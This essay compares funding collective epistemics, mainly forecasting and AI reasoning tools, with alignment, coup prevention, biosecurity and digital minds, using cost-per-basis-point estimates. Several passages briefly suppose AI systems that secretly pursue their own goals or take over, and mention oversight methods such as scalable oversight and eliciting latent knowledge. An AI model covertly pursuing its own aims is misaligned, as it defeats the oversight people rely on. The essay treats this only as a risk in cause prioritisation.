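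Better evidence on g would have to come from inside organisations. The same commenter knew of no randomised trials of whether forecasts change what organisations do, but was working on one. Another participant, who has set up internal prediction markets for companies and governments since 2006, asked why nobody had paid for studies of the few organisations that truly integrated forecasts into their work. He also asked how to get leaders to agree in advance how a forecast would change their decision. If they did, researchers could later count how often forecasts had changed decisions.

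## Should collective epistemics rank above other long-term priorities?

A funder deciding whether to back work on collective epistemics needs to know only whether the same money would do more good elsewhere, for instance in AI alignment or pandemic prevention. Few people seem to be paid to make that comparison. Gooen heard that in mid-2025 Coefficient Giving had removed or restructured its team for comparing global catastrophic risks, though he knew of no public announcement. Many of the people who rank these causes also work on one of them. Gooen himself runs a research institute whose work includes forecasting.

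### Better judgement as a multiplier

The usual argument for putting epistemics first is that it improves decisions about everything else. A government that weighs evidence well should make better choices about pandemics, AI and digital minds. Forethought's *AI for epistemics: the good, the bad and the ugly* suggests that shaping AI's effect on how people reason could be among the most effective ways to get through an intelligence explosion safely.

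*Doing good while clueless* adds that we can't foresee many of the long-run effects of our actions, and recommends making future people wiser, more capable and better coordinated so that they can deal with problems we didn't expect. For example, a stockpile of masks would be little help in a cyberattack, but good judgement would be useful in both a cyberattack and a pandemic.

Suppose a society faces ten dangerous decisions, each with a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe. A general project that cuts each chance by a tenth removes about one percentage point of total risk. A specialist project that halves the risk of a single decision removes half a point. The general project does more good, although its effect on any one decision is a fifth as large.

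But improving ten decisions slightly may be much harder than improving one a lot, because the ten involve different people who listen to different advisers. Tereick's *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* (2024) announced that the funder would treat forecasting as its own cause. In the comments, the forecaster Eli Lifland worries that even excellent AI forecasters won't convince people, since people often hold beliefs for status or to fit in with friends. He also suspects that the beliefs most worth changing are among the most tribal, in which case investing in collective epistemics would do the least to change them.

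In the same discussion, a commenter called Habryka guesses that forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have shifted more charitable money in recent years than any other research. This is some evidence that forecasts can change behaviour and redirect large sums. But the donors belonged to a movement that prides itself on following evidence, and heads of government may be less responsive. The example also doesn't show that the money went to a better use.

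Keeping AI under human control is a multiplier too, just as improving collective epistemics is. It protects every later decision, because people can't make those decisions if they have lost control.

### Does alignment have to come first?

If an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, people can't safely rely on any tool built on it, especially for answers they can't check. Someone who expects such systems soon has good reason to put alignment first.

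Alignment work may also need fewer things to go right. For a new technique to prevent a catastrophe, researchers have to find it, a developer has to use it, and it has to work. For a forecasting tool to prevent one, somebody has to build it, the right people have to consult it, its answer has to be correct, and those people have to believe the answer and respond effectively. If each of these steps has a 50% chance of success, the technique prevents the catastrophe about 12% of the time and the forecasting tool about 3%.

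Lifland thought in 2024 that most of Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants were worth much less than its AI safety grants, but he wasn't against epistemic work in general. Partly because he thought superintelligent AI could arrive within years, he was most excited about forecasting grants closely related to AI and put AI products for forecasting and reasoning first in a rough ranking.

Finnveden's view that most takeover risk comes from "unforced errors" is the main objection to this ranking. If he is right, the alignment chain also depends on judgement, because a developer who underestimates the danger may not use a costly technique. Suppose a technique would work 80% of the time if used, but there is a 25% chance that managers adopt it, so its overall chance of success is 20%. Research that makes the technique work 90% of the time raises this to 22.5%, while better information that makes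 managers 35% likely to adopt it raises it to 28%.

Those numbers assume that a good technique already exists. If none does, people who see the danger can only refuse to build the AI, and they need their rivals to refuse too. So alignment should come first if the main problem is that nobody knows how to make powerful AI safe. The case for epistemics is stronger if developers know how but won't accept the tradeoffs. Nobody has measured which problem accounts for more of the risk.

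### Surviving and flourishing

We can improve the long-run future by making catastrophe less likely or by making the future better if we avoid one. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill treats the expected value of the future as the product of "Surviving", the probability that we avoid a near-total loss of value this century, and "Flourishing", the expected value of the future if we do.

In his illustration, which uses numbers close to his own views, the chance of Surviving is 80%, and Flourishing, the value of the future if we survive, is 10% of the best feasible future. Guaranteeing survival would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10%, a gain of 2% of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible, without changing the risk of catastrophe, would add 0.8 × 90% = 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would be worth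 as much as guaranteeing survival.

The ratio is very sensitive to the starting point. It is 361 if Surviving is 95% and Flourishing is 5%, and 9,801 if they are 99% and 1%.

MacAskill gives another reason to think Surviving matters less than it seems. A world that narrowly escapes extinction is more likely to be badly coordinated or vulnerable in other ways, so the future we save is probably worse than average. He sees no similar reason to think the worlds we could help flourish are especially likely to perish.

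This supports putting power and values first, because people could survive and understand the facts but still choose badly or have no say. A profile in 80,000 Hours' *Narrations* warns that a few people could end up making all the important decisions about the future. Accurate information wouldn't help the public much against a ruler with an army of loyal robots. MacAskill's suggestions for improving Flourishing include preventing concentrated human power and giving advanced AI good values that it can reflect on.

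However, the figure of 36 compares solving each problem completely, and no funder could do either. Raising Flourishing by one percentage point is worth eight times as much as raising Surviving by one point (0.01 × 0.8 against 0.01 × 0.1), so work on Flourishing has to be at least an eighth as tractable to compete. MacAskill considers tractability the strongest argument against his own view, and claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable. The 10% estimate for Flourishing also depends on contested moral views about what the best future would contain.

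Epistemic work might be one way to make Flourishing more tractable. MacAskill thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. He would rather aim for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future. He thinks it would probably have very little existential risk, room for many moral views, and thoughtful ways of making major decisions. Society can't reach viatopia without good collective judgement, or if one faction has already seized control. Someone who worries about coups might therefore fund tools that help journalists and legislators notice a plot, as well as laws that let them stop it.

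### Leaving out the far future

Many people don't trust estimates about the far future enough to act on a ranking of long-term priorities. Davis (2025) argues in *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization based on philosophical arguments* that most such rankings rest on philosophical evidence too weak to justify much certainty.

Epistemic work can be worth supporting even apart from its long-term effects, because bad judgement does harm now. 80,000 Hours points out that institutions ignored climate scientists for decades, responded poorly to early warnings of COVID-19, and rushed into wars that everyone involved later regretted. Elections also can't hold a government to account unless voters know roughly what it is doing. Tereick planned to fund forecasting for global health as well as for catastrophic risks, and one commenter suggested forecasting which new drugs would prove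 safe and effective.

Present-day charities are hard to match. If it costs about $5,000 to save a life, $100 million saves 20,000 people. Suppose an epistemic programme of the same size gives a government a one-percentage-point better chance of saving 100,000 people in the next pandemic. That is worth 1,000 lives on average, so the programme would have to improve the chance by 20 points to match. A defender could reply that honest public debate is worth having for its own sake, and that nobody judges courts or elections by the number of lives they save. I think this is a good reason for a democracy to pay for such work, but a charitable funder can't use it to compare the work with malaria nets.

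Someone sceptical about the far future could still rank alignment above epistemics, because AI also poses a risk to people alive today. Jones counts the value of existing lives in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that large.

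### Five causes compared

80,000 Hours lists power-seeking AI, extreme power concentration and engineered pandemics among its core problems. It lists AI-enhanced decision-making and the moral status of digital minds under "emerging priorities". The table compares these five causes, and nearly all of its entries are judgements.

| Cause | Scale | Neglectedness | Tractability | Speed of feedback | Risk of harm |
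|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Very large if AI takeover is a serious risk | Moderate | Disputed | Fast on today's models, poor for superhuman ones | May speed up AI or draw attention to its power |
| Preventing AI-enabled coups | Very large if a regime could last | High | Rules are possible now, but powerful people may resist | Slow, since coups are rare | Safeguards could help whoever controls them |
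| Biosecurity | Large, even counting only people alive now | Lower, since governments already pay for some of it | Fairly good | Fast for drills and natural outbreaks, poor for engineered ones | Research may spread dangerous knowledge |
| Digital minds | Enormous if they can suffer, otherwise small | Very high | Unclear without an agreed test | Almost none | People may grant rights to the wrong systems |
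| Epistemics | Large if it reaches key decisions | High where there is little profit | Good for building tools, doubtful for adoption | Weeks for forecasts, none for much of philosophy | May entrench errors or help plotters |

The feedback column is based on the most measurement, because researchers score forecasts and test current models. The figures for neglectedness are rough. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* estimates that the AI safety community has between 300 and 10,000 people. The columns for scale and risk of harm are based almost entirely on judgement.

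The risk of doing harm isn't limited to work on epistemics. Sempere isn't sure that the AI safety community has done more good than harm, since people close to it were involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Potentially great ways forecasting can improve the longterm* calls mass-appeal forecasting "probably net positive", with the reservation that altruistic groups may currently reason better than everyone else and could lose that advantage if their methods spread. This worry makes sense if the methods would mostly help people with worse aims, though it is an odd one for anyone who wants a better-informed society.

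Slow feedback may also be a reason to put more human effort into a cause. One reader of *AI for epistemics* thinks AI is quickly accelerating fields where feedback is fast and easy to get, such as maths and coding, but helping little with philosophy or long-range strategy. That reader still couldn't rely on AI to assess a paper in an unfamiliar field. Another reader expected AI's general reasoning to catch up. If it doesn't, AI will soon do much of the coding in alignment research, but people will still have to do most of the thinking about digital minds.

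### What epistemic work must achieve to break even

To compare epistemics with direct work, we need to estimate how much it costs to reduce existential risk by one basis point. Published estimates range from a few million dollars to tens of billions, partly because people use them to answer different questions.

Some estimates give the value of cutting extinction risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points). If seven billion people are alive and malaria nets can save a life for $5,000, the cut saves 700,000 lives on average and is worth $3.5 billion. Counting only people alive now, that is the most a donor should pay for it before nets become the better buy. The actual cost of the cut is a separate question. Sempere, for example, values a good pair of headphones at $6,000 or more but wouldn't pay that much, because excellent ones cost less than $500.

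Open Philanthropy's figure of $20 billion per basis point is also easy to misread. A commenter on *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off* (2021) said that it was a conservative estimate for research into faster responses to new pathogens, and that Open Philanthropy thought work on AI risk was more cost-effective.

In the same discussion, a researcher called Linch gave more useful benchmarks. He was comfortable funding projects at about $100 million per basis point if the estimate was robust, and leaned towards paying $300 million if the opportunity was urgent. At $1 billion, he leaned weakly against funding but thought research was worthwhile. In 2022 he added that these numbers were "very not robust" and that he feared people would copy them from one another.

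Sempere derives a lower limit of $5.4 million by supposing that the existential risk community spends all its money and removes all the risk. Anything that cheap would be an outstanding opportunity. He derives an upper limit of $3 billion by imagining a project that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and reduces the risk from 100% to zero. For technical AI safety research, he estimates a cost between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion.

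He also quotes default figures from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, for a hypothetical project that reduces risk by 0.6% for $8–20 billion. He converts this to $1.6–4 million per basis point, but 0.6% is 60 basis points, so the cost per basis point is $133–333 million.

With the illustrative values from the gain formula, closing the whole gap between present and good judgement would gain 700 basis points, but 560 of those would come about anyway, leaving 140. A $100 million programme that closes a share g of the gap therefore gains 140 × g basis points. To match direct work at $100 million per basis point, it must gain one basis point, so g must be 1/140, or about 0.7%. If the programme halves the error wherever it changes people's minds, it must change minds in about one important decision in 70.

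| Cost of one basis point through direct work | Share of the gap that $100 million must close | Important decisions in which it must change minds |
|---|---|---|
| $5.4 million (Sempere's lower limit) | 13% | 1 in 4 |
| $100 million (Linch would fund) | 0.7% | 1 in 70 |
| $300 million (Linch might fund if urgent) | 0.24% | 1 in 210 |
| $1 billion (Linch leans against) | 0.07% | 1 in 700 |
| $3 billion (Sempere's upper limit) | 0.02% | 1 in 2,100 |

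The weighted average of g for an undecided funder was about 0.14%, which puts the cost of epistemic work at roughly $525 million per basis point. That is about five times the cost of the direct work Linch would gladly fund, but less than the cost of the work he leans against funding. On these numbers, epistemics ranks below good direct work but is still worth some research and early funding. However, both the estimate of g and the benchmarks are guesses.

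### Why funders might support both

Epistemics may deserve some of the money even if direct work is better on average, because returns usually diminish as funders use up the best opportunities. Suppose the good a cause does grows with the square root of the money spent on it, and alignment does twice as much good as epistemics for the same sum. The best way to divide $100 million is then $80 million for alignment and $20 million for epistemics, which does about 12% more good than giving it all to alignment. If alignment does ten times as much good, epistemics should get only about $1 million.

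This reasoning applies to funders as a group. A donor with $1,000 barely affects the returns in either field, and can give it all to whichever needs it more. Returns also depend on what others spend. Only a handful of projects were working on epistemic tools in 2025, so good opportunities are more likely to remain there than in a crowded field. *Doing good while clueless* also recommends a varied portfolio, but because nobody knows which approach will work. It adds that each approach should be reversible.

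Some projects serve both causes. In his overview for Forethought, Finnveden highlights three areas of alignment research that could also improve people's judgement:

- Scalable oversight helps people supervise AI on work they can't fully check.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation studies how a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model.
- Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report what it really knows.

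With such methods, people could distrust an AI's unsupported claims but accept an argument after checking a sample of its steps. Finnveden expects the methods to help most where feedback is poor, so they would help more with understanding the world than with building new technology. Forethought also expects the outcome to depend increasingly on how well AI systems reason, so work on collective epistemics may overlap more with alignment over time.

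A project that serves two causes can be worthwhile even when neither cause would justify it alone. Suppose $100 million spent on truthful AI buys 0.6 basis points through alignment and 0.6 through better human decisions. The total of 1.2 would pass a bar of $100 million per basis point. But if half of the second benefit comes from preventing the same takeovers as the first, that half has been counted twice, so the true total is 0.9 and the project falls short.

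When someone chooses a career, their own skills may matter more than the average value of a cause. Suppose a typical person does half as much good in epistemics as in alignment. A former civil servant whom ministers trust might be four times as effective as a typical person in epistemics but only average in alignment, and would do twice as much good in epistemics as in alignment. 80,000 Hours recommends epistemics mainly to entrepreneurial people with strong judgement who cope well with ambiguity, because the field has few ready-made jobs. It recommends more mature fields to a wider range of people.

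### Facts that would change the order

A lower risk of catastrophe would favour epistemics in this comparison, as long as lasting lock-in remained a danger. If the chance of a catastrophe during the transition is 1% instead of 10%, and direct work still removes the same proportion of it, then spending $100 million on direct work lowers the risk by only a tenth of a basis point. An epistemic programme would need to close 0.2% of the gap to match that, down from 0.7%. If lock-in is not a danger, the programme must close 1% of the gap, whatever the risk of catastrophe.

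The comparison also depends on how much companies would build anyway. If only 5% of the results depend on the programme, instead of the 20% assumed above, the programme must close about 2.9% of the gap to match direct work at $100 million per basis point. A funder who learned that a start-up was about to release the same tool would have good reason to spend the money on alignment instead.

Evidence about why decisions go wrong could raise or lower the ranking of collective epistemics. Researchers could study cases in which an AI company went ahead despite a known danger, to find out whether its managers misjudged the risk or understood it but feared losing to a rival. Misjudgement would strengthen the case for forecasting tools, while fear of rivals would favour enforceable agreements.
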